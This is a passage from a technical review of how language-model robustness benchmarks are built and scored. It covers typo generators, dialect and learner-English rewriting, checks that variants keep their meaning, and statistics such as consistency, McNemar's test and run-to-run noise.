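A program can produce typing errors without understanding the sentence, but realistic errors depend on how people type. MulTypo first sets the number of errors to insert by multiplying the number of words by a chosen rate. The full standard version of John's problem, which has 42 words, would receive 4, 17 and 29 errors at the rates of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 that Zhao and colleagues tested. One word can receive several errors, so the share of misspelled words can be lower than the rate.

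The program then chooses a word, with longer words more likely to be picked. The probability for a word w with |w| letters is:

P(w) = √|w| / Σ√|w|

where the sum covers all the words in the text. "Missing", with seven letters, is therefore almost twice as likely to receive the first error as "is". After each error, the program halves the word's weight, which spreads the errors out. Within a word it favours later letters, as earlier research found more slips in the middle and at the end.

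Finally, it makes one of four edits:

- **Replacement** swaps a letter for one on a neighbouring key, as in "ideaa" for "ideas".
- **Insertion** adds a letter, as if the typist had hit two keys at once ("greenm").
- **Deletion** leaves a letter out ("coorless" for "colorless").
- **Transposition** swaps two adjacent letters, but only if a touch typist would use different hands for them ("furioulsy" for "furiously").

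The keyboard constraints make the errors look more natural. Zhao and colleagues compared MulTypo with a simpler program that made the same four edits but ignored the keyboard layout. Participants saw 15 sentences from each program and judged whether the errors looked natural. In English, they rated an average of 10.0 sentences from MulTypo as natural, compared with 4.8 from the simpler program. MulTypo did significantly better in eleven of twelve languages. In Arabic, the simpler program scored slightly higher, but the difference was not significant.

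Models also performed better on text with MulTypo's errors than on text with the simpler program's, possibly because their training data contained similar mistakes. The same model could therefore show different robustness gaps on two benchmarks with the same number of typing errors.

MulTypo assumes someone typing with ten fingers on a full keyboard. It does not model thumb typing on a phone, autocorrection, or misspellings such as "definately" by people who do not know the correct form. Its rule for skipping words that contain a number may also skip more words than intended. If its list of number words includes "one", a literal implementation would never misspell "money".

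### Paraphrases

For paraphrases in standard English, a single prompt can replace the lists of features and the guidelines. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o mini to reword 52,966 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks. They asked the model for five different paraphrases that kept the original meaning and avoided negations. It had to keep questions as questions and complete any sentence fragment "in a natural way". They left the answer options and their order unchanged. Across the 34 models tested, accuracy fell on the paraphrases, but the ranking stayed fairly stable.

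Two of the instructions could damage certain questions. In HellaSwag, the answer options continue the source text, so if that text ends in a fragment and the model completes it, the options may no longer fit. The instruction to avoid negations is hard to follow without changing the meaning of a question such as "Which of these is not a mammal?" Because these problems come from the prompt, generating more paraphrases with it would repeat them.

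GPT-4o mini refused to paraphrase a few questions, usually because of explicit language, and the team dropped them. The paper reports 31 such questions and puts their share at less than 0.0004%, but 31 out of 52,966 is about 0.06%. The figures for the individual benchmarks add up to 52,953 usable questions, which leaves only 13 missing. The table's total is 52,935, so someone probably swapped two digits. The effect on the results is negligible either way, but the list of questions shows how many were dropped.

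A more important limitation is that GPT-4o mini was also one of the 34 models tested. Its own wording may be easier for it than for other models. Paraphrasing a sample of the questions with a different model would show whether this affected its score.

### Frozen corpora and generators

| Method | What remains afterwards | What could change the texts in a second run |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting by speakers (ReDial) | A frozen corpus and the writers' instructions | The writers' choices |
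| Grammatical rules (VALUE, *Multi-VALUE*) | A program | The parser, other libraries or the random seed |
| Prompted language model (*Trans-EnV*, the paraphrases by Lunardi and colleagues) | Prompts, any guidelines and the settings for a particular model | The model, its random choices or the order of the edits |
| Typing errors (MulTypo) | A small program and its keyboard layouts | The random seed, the keyboard layout or the list of protected words |

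Code cannot regenerate ReDial, and even the same thirteen speakers, working from the same instructions, would choose different words a second time. If the files were lost, another team could repeat the study but not recover the test. New questions require new human work, but everyone who uses the existing corpus tests models on the same sentences.

Once the software versions and the random seed are fixed, a rule-based generator always produces the same output from the same input. That output can still be wrong. VALUE, for example, could replace "probably" with "def" in the same places every time. However, an outsider can trace such an error to one entry in a list, correct it and convert the questions again. The corrected texts form a new version of the benchmark, and its scores are not strictly comparable with the old ones.

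When a prompted language model produces the variants, the same code may later give different output. The paraphrasing prompt by Lunardi and colleagues is short enough to copy by hand, but it ran on a model that OpenAI controls. If OpenAI updates the model, the same prompt may produce different paraphrases, and if OpenAI withdraws it, nobody outside the company can run the original process. The team published its paraphrases, so others can still use the test in either case.

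*Trans-EnV* is less exposed to this risk. Lee and colleagues used GPT-4 to write the guidelines, which they can keep as text. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.3, which apply the guidelines and check the results, are available for download, so a team can store the exact versions. Random choices may still produce different sentences in another run. Replacing Gemma 2 with a newer model could also change the robustness gap of every tested model, even if the tested models stayed the same.

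Anyone can make a frozen corpus by saving a generator's output, but they cannot reconstruct the generator from the corpus. If people then correct the corpus, the generator can no longer reproduce it. Speakers corrected the Chicano and Indian English questions for *Multi-VALUE*, so running the program again would produce only the uncorrected versions.

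## Checking that a variant still asks the same question

In John's problem, the school pays half the cost of the trip, and the accepted answer is $100. Suppose a generator drops the word "half", so the variant says only that the school will pay. A careful model would answer that John needs no more money, and the evaluation code would mark it wrong. The results would look the same if the question were intact and the model had misunderstood the dialect. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to check meaning preservation, which is whether the variant still asks the same question and has the same correct answer.

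### How damaged items lower a score

Call a variant damaged if it fails this check and intact if it passes. Let v be the share of variants that are intact, a the model's accuracy on those, and g the share of damaged variants on which the model's answer still matches the accepted one. Out of N variants, the intact ones yield v·a·N correct answers and the damaged ones yield (1 − v)·g·N. Adding these and dividing by N gives:

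observed accuracy = v·a + (1 − v)·g

Suppose a model answers 95% of the source items correctly and also 95% of the intact variants, so the new wording doesn't lower its accuracy. If 80% of the variants are intact and the model is never marked correct on a damaged one, its observed accuracy is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.76. The benchmark would report a robustness gap of 19 points, all of it caused by the damaged variants.

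If the model's accuracy on the source items is b, and the damaged variants came from questions of ordinary difficulty, the gap splits into two parts:

robustness gap = v·(b − a) + (1 − v)·(b − g)

The first part is the model's fragility and the second is the generator's damage. A published gap gives only their sum.

The value of g depends on the answer format. When the answer is a number, g is close to zero unless the model guesses what the question was meant to be or remembers the original from its training data. With four options, blind guessing gives g = 0.25 and raises the observed accuracy in the example from 76% to 81%. With two options, g = 0.5 and the observed accuracy is 86%. If the instructions allow the model to reply that no option fits, and it does so whenever a question makes no sense, g is zero.

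### What the makers of *Trans-EnV* checked

Graduate students judged 150 edited questions for Lee and colleagues, 25 from each of six candidate rewriting models. By majority vote, they found 132 (88%) valid. Every model except Llama 3.1 8B produced 23 or 24 valid outputs out of 25. Of the 18 failures, 17 lost the question's meaning and only one broke the guideline, so a model that followed the guidelines more closely would not have solved the problem.

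Gemma 2 27B's 23 out of 25 is the figure that applies to the finished benchmark, but a sample this small is compatible with a true rate from about 75% to 98%. The students saw one feature at a time, whereas learner-style GSM8K questions received an average of 2.6, after a separate step had simplified their vocabulary. If each edit has a 92% chance of keeping the meaning and errors are independent, a question with the average number of edits has only about an 80% chance of keeping its meaning.

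The automatic checker should catch some of these failures. To test it, the team sampled 200 outputs that Llama 3.3 70B had accepted and 200 that it had rejected, and people labelled whether each one preserved the meaning. The checker had a precision of 83.6% and a recall of 97.0%. Precision is the share of positive verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of true positives that the checker finds. Lee and colleagues do not define which verdict counts as positive, and the two possibilities have very different consequences (the counts are approximate, because 83.6% of 200 is not a whole number):

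| If "positive" means | Damaged outputs among the 200 accepted | Sound outputs among the 200 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning preserved | About 33 | About 5 |
| Meaning altered | About 5 | About 33 |

Under the first reading, one accepted output in six is damaged, compared with one in forty under the second, where the checker's main fault is rejecting good edits. The first reading seems more natural, because the human annotators labelled whether meaning was preserved and the paper later praises the checker for recognising "meaning-preserving transformations". The second is possible because the checker was prompted to say whether the meaning was altered or lost, so a "yes" means damage. One line in the evaluation script would show which reading is correct.

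The checker's leniency about prepositions also does more harm in arithmetic than it would in conversation, because a price that fell "by $20" and one that fell "to $20" lead to different answers. In the garbled question about Joe's cars from the previous section, the edit also changed the next sentence, so that Joe sells "20% this one" instead of "20% these ones". Every number is still there, but the 20% now seems to apply to a single car. Nevertheless, the answer to a question about errors and noise in the release's datasheet is "we have verified that there are no errors in the datasets".

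### An independent audit

Liu and colleagues, the Harvard team that combined learner English with typing errors, checked the generator's output manually. They drew 45 source prompts at random, ten each from MMLU, GSM8K and HellaSwag, and five each from MT-Bench, IFEval and AlpacaFarm. Each prompt had eight learner-style versions at level A, for 360 variants in total. Two team members compared every variant with its source and judged whether it kept the overall meaning and whether it kept the information needed for the task. A third member settled disagreements. The team counted a variant as keeping its core content only if it met both criteria.

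The range of 60.0% to 73.3% given at the start for learner-style variants is based on this standard. Among variants that contained only typing errors, the share that kept their core content fell from 88.3% at an error rate of 0.1 to 76.7% at 0.4 and 63.3% at 0.7. These averages weight the six benchmarks equally.

The learner-style figures are well below the 88% that Lee and colleagues reported, but the two checks measured different things. The students judged single edits, while the Harvard raters judged finished questions after all the edits and vocabulary simplification. Accumulating errors would produce roughly this gap. If one accepted edit in six is damaged, as the first reading of the checker's precision implies, about 62% of questions with 2.6 edits would be undamaged, compared with about 94% under the second reading. This is weak evidence for the first reading, because the calculation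 assumes that errors are independent and that each sampled output contained one new edit.

The audit is too small to rank the first languages. A single AlpacaFarm prompt changes a language's average by 3.3 points, and the margin of error for each language is about 15 points either way. The raters belonged to the research team, knew which text was the original and may have been stricter or more lenient than outsiders. The choice of prompts also affects the results. In a second sample, which combined learner English with typing errors, 91.7%, 79.2% and 70.8% of variants kept their core content at the three rates. These figures are higher than those for typing errors alone, although learner-style rewriting can hardly repair a misspelled question. The second sample used only two source prompts per benchmark, and Liu and colleagues warn against comparing its results with those of the learner-style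 audit.

Models can sometimes answer a variant that fails the audit. GPT-5.2 answered 87.4% of the French-style GSM8K questions correctly. If only 73.3% of those questions had been intact and the rest had earned no credit, it could not have scored above 73.3%. Either French-style rewriting damaged a smaller share of GSM8K questions than of prompts overall, or the model often worked out what a damaged question was meant to ask. Putting the audit's percentages into the formula therefore cannot establish a model's true robustness on one benchmark.

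### Reading the mathematics scores again

Damage on this scale affects how to read the published results of *Trans-EnV*. The seven models that Lee and colleagues tested scored between 91.1% and 96.4% on the original GSM8K. On the learner-style versions at level A, six of them averaged between 74.5% and 76.5%, although the models came from several companies and differed in size and training. The seventh, GPT-4o mini, averaged 71.6%. By contrast, the choice of first language could change a single model's score by 16 points.

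The later Harvard results fit the same pattern. The table compares Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Lee and colleagues tested, with two models that Liu and colleagues tested on GSM8K questions from the same generator.

| First language (level A) | Features applied per question | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.2 | LLaMA-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original questions) | 0 | 96.1% | 96.8% | 76.9% |
| French | 1.15 | 86.1% | 87.4% | 65.5% |
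| Mandarin | 2.02 | 75.3% | 76.0% | 57.3% |
| German | 2.15 | 79.9% | 81.5% | 60.5% |
| Arabic | 3.06 | 70.2% | 71.7% | 54.5% |
| Japanese | 3.20 | 80.0% | 80.6% | 59.9% |
| Portuguese | 3.30 | 70.4% | 72.1% | 52.7% |
| Russian | 3.53 | 74.7% | 75.6% | 55.9% |
| Spanish | 3.53 | 70.8% | 72.6% | 53.5% |

GPT-5.2, a newer model from a different company, scored within two points of Gemini 2.5 Pro for every first language. We would expect such close scores if both models answered nearly all the intact questions correctly and the share of intact questions limited their scores.

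If damaged questions were the only cause of the gap and never earned credit, every model would keep the same fraction of its original accuracy. Averaged over the eight first languages, GPT-5.2 kept 80% and DeepSeek-V3.2 kept 79%, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B each kept 75%. The fractions are close, but the few extra points the small models lost are a plausible sign of real fragility.

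The number of edits supports the same conclusion. Damaged questions could explain Gemini 2.5 Pro's whole gap only if each edit spoiled between 6% and 11% of the questions, depending on the first language. The graduate students found 2 of Gemma 2's 25 edits (8%) invalid.

Damaged items therefore probably account for a substantial part of the learner-style gap on GSM8K. This is an inference from published averages that Lee and colleagues do not draw. They suggest that models do worse on the English of Arabic and Turkish speakers partly because those languages are rarer in training data than French and Italian. That explanation fits poorly with the results for Spanish and Portuguese, which are not rare online but produced some of the lowest scores. The generator applied more than three features to the average Spanish-style or Portuguese-style question and about one to the average French-style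 question.

Lee and colleagues also found that learner-style rewriting lowered accuracy by 22.6% on reasoning tasks and 10.9% on knowledge tests, and concluded that reasoning is more sensitive to variation. Rewriting that damaged the questions could produce the same difference, because losing one word is more likely to change the answer to an arithmetic problem than the answer to a question about a capital city.

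### Scores below chance

The results on WinoGrande are stranger. Its questions ask which of two words or phrases fits a blank in a sentence, so guessing gets about half of them right. The seven models scored between 70.5% and 91.1% on the original questions. On the learner-style versions, all 140 published scores (seven models on twenty learner varieties) were below 50%, and the lowest was 31.6%.

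Difficult wording alone cannot easily produce a score this low, because a model that understood nothing and guessed would do better. The team also dropped questions whose vocabulary was too hard, leaving 945 of 1,267 at level A, but this cannot easily explain the score either. Gemini 2.5 Pro had got about 113 of the original questions wrong. Even if all 113 had been among the 945, it would have scored 88% on the original versions of those questions, compared with its average of 44.8% on the level A versions.

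Grammatical features also seem an unlikely cause. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered 68.3% of the WinoGrande questions in Newfoundland English, which contained an average of 7.6 features each, but only 44.9% of the French-style versions at level A, which contained an average of 1.1. For learner varieties, but not for dialects, the generator also replaces advanced words with simpler ones, and this could break a WinoGrande question. In "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because the ___ is too big", for example, it might change "trophy" to "prize" but leave "trophy" among the answer options, so that neither option would match the sentence properly. The generator might also delete a blank in subject position, since omitting the subject is a feature listed for several first languages.

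It is uncertain whether this happened, but a small experiment by Lee and colleagues suggests that replacing vocabulary can lower scores. They varied the share of advanced words that could remain in TruthfulQA questions. With the usual limit of 15%, Llama 3.3 70B scored 65.3% on the Italian-style version at level A. A stricter limit of 5%, which forces more replacements, lowered the score to 63.2%, and a looser limit of 25% raised it to 66.8%. They suggest that the additional replacements may have harmed meaning or coherence.

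### Unreadable answers and real fragility

A scoring fault could also explain scores below chance. Lee and colleagues told models to begin their last sentence with "The answer is", and the evaluation code took whatever followed as the answer. Models could write at most 2,048 tokens (pieces of words), so a model that reasoned at length about a confusing question might have been cut off before it gave an answer. Lee and colleagues also allowed models to reply "none of the above", which is reasonable when a question is broken but never matches the accepted answer.

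At least two of the published results suggest a fault of this kind somewhere. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 79.4% on the original HellaSwag but between 84.3% and 87.3% in all 18 dialects, although dialect should not make the questions easier. On AlpacaFarm, its win rate was 84.0% with the original instructions, about 41% in each of eight dialects, and between 76.7% and 83.3% in learner English. Australian English seems unlikely to halve the win rate when basic learner English barely affects it. Differences between runs or in the scoring are a more likely cause than the language.

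For GSM8K, however, unreadable answers are probably not the main explanation. Liu and colleagues allowed only 100 new tokens per reply and marked a reply wrong whenever their program could not read it. If such replies had caused most of the drop, two teams with such different limits would probably have obtained different scores, but the scores of their strongest models are within two points of each other. WinoGrande has no second set of results, so broken questions, unreadable answers or both could explain the drop. Someone with the raw outputs could count the replies that named neither option, but the datasheet lists only each item's transformed text, answer choices and label, not model replies.

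The other possible explanation is that models really are fragile, and the evidence for this comes from benchmarks with stricter checks. In ReDial, where people wrote and checked every variant, Lin and colleagues found a significant drop in performance for every model they tested except Llama 3 8B. They used McNemar's test, which compares the number of pairs a model got right only in one dialect with the number it got right only in the other, and corrected for the number of comparisons.

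Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Request*, tested whether assistants that search a user's email still answer correctly when the user words a request differently. They used the rules of *Multi-VALUE* for the dialect variants, and kept only variants that passed a series of checks. With GPT-5.6 Terra, accuracy was 92.8% on the original requests and fell by 3.9 points in Indian English, 2.7 in both Nigerian and Black South African English, and 2.6 in Colloquial Singapore English. All four drops were statistically significant.

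These two studies make it hard to dismiss dialect gaps as the result of bad variants, and some of the gaps are wide. On ReDial, o1 lost only 2.6 points, but GPT-4o lost 11.6. On ToolTalk, which tests whether a model can carry out requests with software tools, GPT-5.6 Terra's success rate fell by 14.7 points in Indian English and 8.7 in Colloquial Singapore English.

Neither study tested the English of learners with a particular first language. Chen and colleagues tested requests with artificial learner-like slips, which had no significant effect on the email questions but lowered GPT-5.6 Terra's success rate on ToolTalk by 9.3 points. Real fragility may therefore explain part of the learner-style gap on GSM8K, but these results do not show how much.

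### Better checks

Some damage is easy to detect. Before applying the dialect rules, Chen and colleagues masked usernames, addresses, times and event names, then restored them afterwards. A program confirmed that every number and protected term was still there. This check would catch the loss of John's $300, but it would miss the loss of "half" or the change from "these ones" to "this one". Chen and colleagues therefore also used a language model, GPT-5.4, to judge whether each variant requested exactly the same information. Two of the authors labelled 120 variants by hand and agreed with each other completely on that question. All 120 were style variants, such as formal or indirect requests, so the hand check did not cover the dialect variants.

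As a control that other benchmarks could copy, the same study had the model rephrase some requests without adding a marked style. On the email questions, these plain rewrites changed accuracy by at most half a point. A large drop would have suggested a problem with the rewriting process itself. A rule-based or feature-by-feature generator would need a different control, such as the simplified vocabulary without any grammatical features.

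Independent speakers can judge whether a strange sentence is damaged or merely unfamiliar to the researchers, but the reliability of their judgements depends on the variety. Among the native speakers who rated models' replies for Li and de Wynter, agreement was 0.98 for AAVE but only 0.51 for Cornish English. On average, language models used as judges matched the speakers' majority verdict on 83.7% of the AAVE replies but only 55.5% of the Cornish ones, which is close to chance for a yes-or-no question. These ratings covered more than meaning, but the results are a reason not to rely on a model as the only checker for a variety with few speakers.

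A more direct method is to have people answer the variants without seeing the source items. They then have only the text the model had, whereas readers who can see the original can fill in a missing word without noticing. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) used this method for an early benchmark, AdvGLUE. It applied 14 attack methods, including misspellings, synonyms and changed sentence structure, to standard language-understanding tasks. Five people, each of whom had scored at least 85% in a training round, answered every automatically altered item that reached the human stage. An item stayed in the benchmark only if at least four of the five chose its original label.

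At least half of the altered items that people examined in Wang and colleagues' study were unfit for use. Of those items, 30% to 40% were dropped because people disagreed about them, and another 20% to 30% because the answer had changed. Automatic filters had already removed 60% to 80% of all the altered items, either because the items did not fool several models or because too many words had changed, and neither reason proves that the meaning changed. The abstract's figure, that around 90% of the altered items changed the meaning or misled human annotators, is often quoted in a way that overstates the damage. Wang and colleagues also warned that unreliable labels tend to make models look less robust than they are.

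On the items that survived, a single human annotator matched the majority 85% to 92% of the time, depending on the task, so a model that scores 88% may have no room left to improve. For dialect and learner English, the people answering the variants should know the variety, and a comparable group should answer the source items. The difference between the two groups' accuracy then shows how much the variation lowers human performance.

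Once the checks have identified damaged variants, the fairest treatment is to remove each one along with its source item and recalculate both accuracies on the remaining pairs. In the earlier example, with 20 damaged variants out of 100, the 19-point gap would shrink to zero. Liu and colleagues recommend this kind of analysis but did not carry it out. The people who decide what to exclude should not know which items the models got wrong. If they examine only the failures, they will remove damaged items that a model got wrong and keep those it got right by luck.

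Excluding variants that fail the check is more likely to remove those with the most changes. A generator that copied every question unchanged would pass every time. *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery* (2026) reports that text with fewer changes can score higher on meaning preservation than real dialect does, so it uses the measure as a guardrail and not as a measure of success. A benchmark should report the preservation rate for changed items only and the number of features that remain after exclusion.

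### What the audit needed

The Harvard audit was possible because Lee and colleagues had published both their variants and their generator. An outsider who has only the variants can compare them with the public source questions and find damage. Reading a few dozen WinoGrande items would show whether the blanks and the answer options still match. The generator let Liu and colleagues check versions that the original study had not included. That study had used only five first languages for the three open-ended benchmarks, and the audit added German, Japanese, Mandarin, Portuguese and Russian. An outsider can also run a broken question through the generator one step at a time to see whether the vocabulary replacement, a grammatical feature or a lenient checker was responsible.

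The audit's labels are not public, so anyone who wants to recalculate the scores without the damaged items has to ask Liu and colleagues for the labels or repeat the audit.

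## Turning answers into a robustness score

After the checks, a team has a grid of results, with one row for each source item, one column for each version of it, and a right or wrong answer in every cell. Readers want a single number from this grid, but several scores can be computed from it, and they can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

### Two models with the same gap

Suppose that two models each answer 900 of 1,000 source items correctly, and 870 of the 1,000 variants. Both have a robustness gap of 3 points. Matching each variant with its source item shows how they got there:

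| Result | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both wordings | 870 | 820 |
| Right only in the standard wording (losses) | 30 | 80 |
| Right only in the variant (gains) | 0 | 50 |
| Wrong in both wordings | 100 | 50 |

Consistency is the share of items with the same result, right or wrong, in both wordings. It is 97% for Model A (870 + 100 out of 1,000) and 87% for Model B (820 + 50). The models still have the same gap because Model B's 50 gains offset 50 of its 80 losses. Those gains are half of the 100 questions it failed in standard wording, so its users could often change a result by rephrasing. Engineers would also look for different faults, since Model A's 30 losses may all involve the same dialect feature, while Model B's 80 may have little in common.

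Real models show the same cancellation. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on several paraphrases of each question. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, GPT-4o scored 79.2% both on the original wording and when judged by its most frequent result across all versions of each question. But the two results differed on 9.7% of the questions, so losses on nearly 5% of questions were cancelled out by gains on another 5% or so.

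McNemar's statistic, which Lin and colleagues used on ReDial, tests whether losses outnumber gains by more than chance would explain:

McNemar's statistic = (losses − gains)² / (losses + gains)

The statistic is 30²/30 = 30 for Model A and 30²/130 ≈ 6.9 for Model B. Values above 3.84 are significant at the usual 5% level, so both drops are probably real. If rewording made no difference on average, each changed result would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain. Thirty losses and no gains would then almost never happen, while a split as uneven as 80 to 50 would happen about one time in a hundred. Model A's statistic is about four times as large as Model B's, even though the gap is the same, because the statistic measures the strength of the evidence for a drop, not its size.

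Error bars show the same thing in percentage points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing two models by their difference on each question, and the method works equally well for comparing one model's results on two wordings. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is then 1.9 to 4.1 points for Model A and 0.8 to 5.2 for Model B. With only the totals, a reader would have to treat the two wordings as unrelated sets of questions and would get 0.2 to 5.8 points for both models.

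### What each score measures

| Score | Calculation | Question it answers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute gap | Source accuracy − variant accuracy | How many more questions in a hundred go wrong? | 3 points | 3 points |
| Relative gap | Absolute gap ÷ source accuracy | What share of its original accuracy does the model lose? | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Consistency | Items with the same result in both wordings ÷ all items | How often does rewording leave the result unchanged? | 97% | 87% |
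| Worst case | Source accuracy − lowest accuracy on any set of variants | How large is the loss for the variety that the model handles worst? | 3 points (one set only) | 3 points (one set only) |
| Family score | Items right in every version ÷ all items | How many questions does the model get right however people word them? | 87% | 82% |

The absolute and relative gaps can rank models' robustness differently. On the Arabic-style GSM8K questions in the Harvard study, GPT-5.2 lost more points than LLaMA-3-8B (25.1 against 22.4), but its relative loss was smaller (26% against 29%) because it started from a higher score. The absolute gap better indicates how many extra wrong answers users will see, while the relative gap is better for comparing models with different starting scores.

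In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton (2026) report the relative gap as a ratio. They divide accuracy on paraphrased instructions by accuracy on the original ones and cap the result at 1. Models A and B would both score 0.967. The cap stops an improvement from counting as extra robustness, but it also lowers the average score slightly. If a model is equally good with both wordings, a random fall in the ratio below 1 lowers its score and a random rise above 1 has no effect, so its average over many tests is slightly below 1.

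When each item has several variants, "variant accuracy" needs a definition. Faghih and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 answered 94.0% of the original GSM8K questions correctly. Its average accuracy over all versions was 89.7%, a drop of 4.3 points, but taking the majority result for each question gave 93.6%, a drop of 0.4 points. The average is closer to what people experience, since few of them ask a question in several ways and count the answers.

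An average can also hide one very bad result. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a robustness test from Meta, sorts changes to a prompt into four groups and reports the largest drop within each. Across six multiple-choice benchmarks, padding the prompt with characters such as quotation marks or line breaks lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by an average of 21.6 points, while paraphrasing the question did not lower it. The average drop over the four groups, 11.5 points, matches neither result. A worst-case score suits a team that must not serve any group of users badly, but the lowest of several noisy scores is usually low partly by chance. If a model were equally good in five varieties and the errors in its five scores were independent, the lowest score would on average fall more than one standard error below the model's true accuracy.

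The family score groups each source item with its variants and counts the family as correct only if the model answers every version correctly. This score falls as families grow. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets every version right in 88.5% of families of four but only 73.7% of families of ten. Family scores are therefore comparable only between families of the same size. A single damaged variant is also enough to make a whole family count as wrong.

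A model can be highly consistent without being accurate. In the paraphrase study by Lunardi and colleagues, four of the 34 models had the same accuracy as each other on all six benchmarks, averaging 24%. They probably chose the same option number every time, which would make them perfectly consistent but useless. Among models with up to 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate (correlation −0.51), while among larger models they tended to be more accurate (+0.79). The study also defines consistency by the option chosen, so a switch from one wrong option to another counts as a change, unlike under the definition used for Models A and B.

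### Noise from runs and from questions

Language models usually choose each piece of text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this prediction noise. Data noise comes from the choice of questions, because another equally good set would have produced a somewhat different score. The two add up:

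total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Averaging repeated runs reduces only the prediction variance. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the score. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) analysed five runs of 16 models on 99 programming problems and estimated that repetition could narrow the confidence intervals by at most 2% to 23%, depending on the model, because most of the uncertainty came from the small set of problems.

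Repeating runs helps more when measuring a robustness gap. A hard question tends to be hard in both wordings, so subtracting one result from the other removes much of the data noise, and prediction noise makes up more of what remains. Wang illustrates this with comparisons between models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Without matching results by problem, two models must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant. Matching lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging over runs as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

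Temperature controls how random a model's choices are, and some teams try to remove the randomness by setting it to zero. Rabanser and colleagues did this wherever the model allowed it, but their results still varied across five runs. Rounding in the hardware and the load on a company's servers can change an answer. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. At temperature zero, a model that would otherwise get one true-or-false question right 60% of the time and another 40% of the time would always get the first right and the second wrong. The variation between runs becomes variation between questions, which repeated runs cannot average out.

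Extra variants can't replace extra questions either. Five variants of each of 200 source items produce 1,000 answers, but a model that cannot do the arithmetic in John's problem will probably fail all five versions. Miller measured this effect on MGSM, which contains 250 school mathematics questions, each in ten languages. Treating all 2,500 as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points. Grouping the translations of each question gave 1.62 points, 1.88 times as much, which means the 2,500 questions were as informative as about 700 independent ones.

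The standard error of a robustness gap should be calculated from one difference per source item, which is the result on that item minus the average result over its variants. Another option is to draw random samples of questions, keeping each question with all its paraphrases, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does. Neither the ordinary standard error formula nor its grouped version is safe with few source items. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) finds the usual error bars unreliable below a few hundred items.

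How much of this uncertainty to report depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Data noise matters only for claims about the wider population, but most readers will interpret a robustness score as that kind of claim.

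### Separating wording from chance

Model B's results changed on 130 items. Some of those changes might have happened even if the team had asked the original questions again, and the team cannot tell how many from one run of each wording. Romanou and colleagues estimate that, for most open models, changes to the prompt account for roughly half of the variance in whether answers are right or wrong. Because they ran each version only once, they treat their estimates as upper limits that may include ordinary randomness.

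Running each wording at least twice solves the problem. Suppose that a model has probability p of answering a source item correctly and probability q of answering its variant correctly. The chance of getting different results is then:

- between one run of each wording: p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)
- between two runs of the source item: 2p(1 − p)
- between two runs of the variant: 2q(1 − q)

Subtracting the average of the two same-wording rates from the rate between wordings leaves (p − q)². This is zero if wording makes no difference and positive if it helps or hurts. Over a whole benchmark:

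wording effect = disagreement between wordings − average disagreement between repeated runs

For Model B, disagreement between wordings is 13%. If two runs of the source items disagreed on 9% of items and two runs of the variants on 11%, the average would be 10%, so only 3 of the 13 points would be due to wording. If repeated runs never disagreed, all 13 points would be due to wording. Unlike the gap, this measure also detects wording effects that cancel out across questions.

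Teams with more wordings and runs can fit a statistical model. The model in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) has separate terms for item difficulty, the overall effect of each wording, the effect of a wording on particular items, and repeated runs. On MMLU, the terms involving wording together accounted for only 2.7% of the variance, and accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings.

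This figure and the estimate of one half from *Brittlebench* measure different things, so they do not conflict. Romanou and colleagues analysed individual results, where every change counts. Messing analysed the uncertainty of the average score, which can stay stable even when answers change, because a gain on one question offsets a loss on another. Messing also kept the benchmark questions fixed and varied the prompt around them, while many of the changes in *Brittlebench* altered the questions themselves.

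### Lower scores, similar rankings

Many readers care more about which model is best than about the exact scores. Lunardi and colleagues tested whether paraphrasing the questions changes the models' ranking. Each model answered the original questions and all five sets of paraphrases (52,966 questions in the paper's table, but 53,966 in its text). Depending on the benchmark, the average model gave different answers to different wordings of the same question for 15% to 30% of the questions.

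To imitate users who phrase things differently, the team assembled 1,000 versions of each test, each with a randomly chosen wording of every question. They checked whether each model's original score fell within the middle half of its 1,000 new scores. On MMLU, the original score was above that range for 28 models, within it for five and below it for one.

The paper calls the decline significant but doesn't give its average size. Mean accuracy over all models was 54% on both the first and the fifth paraphrase. On the original questions, it was about 59% with benchmarks weighted equally and about 55% with questions weighted equally. The average drop could therefore be from about one to five points, though this range is rough because the paraphrase figures may cover only some of the questions.

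The model rankings changed little. Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that kept their order minus the share that switched, was above 0.9 on all six benchmarks, so fewer than one pair in twenty switched. But the models' average accuracy ranged from 24% to 87%, and a drop of a few points cannot change the order of models that far apart.

Romanou and colleagues compared six open models with much closer scores and found that a single type of change altered their ranking in 63% of cases. This criterion is stricter, since one swap among the six counts as a change. Changes such as added quotation marks did more damage than paraphrasing. Together, the two studies suggest that the original wording can distinguish a strong model from a weak one, but is not enough to choose between models with similar scores.

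### When every answer must be right

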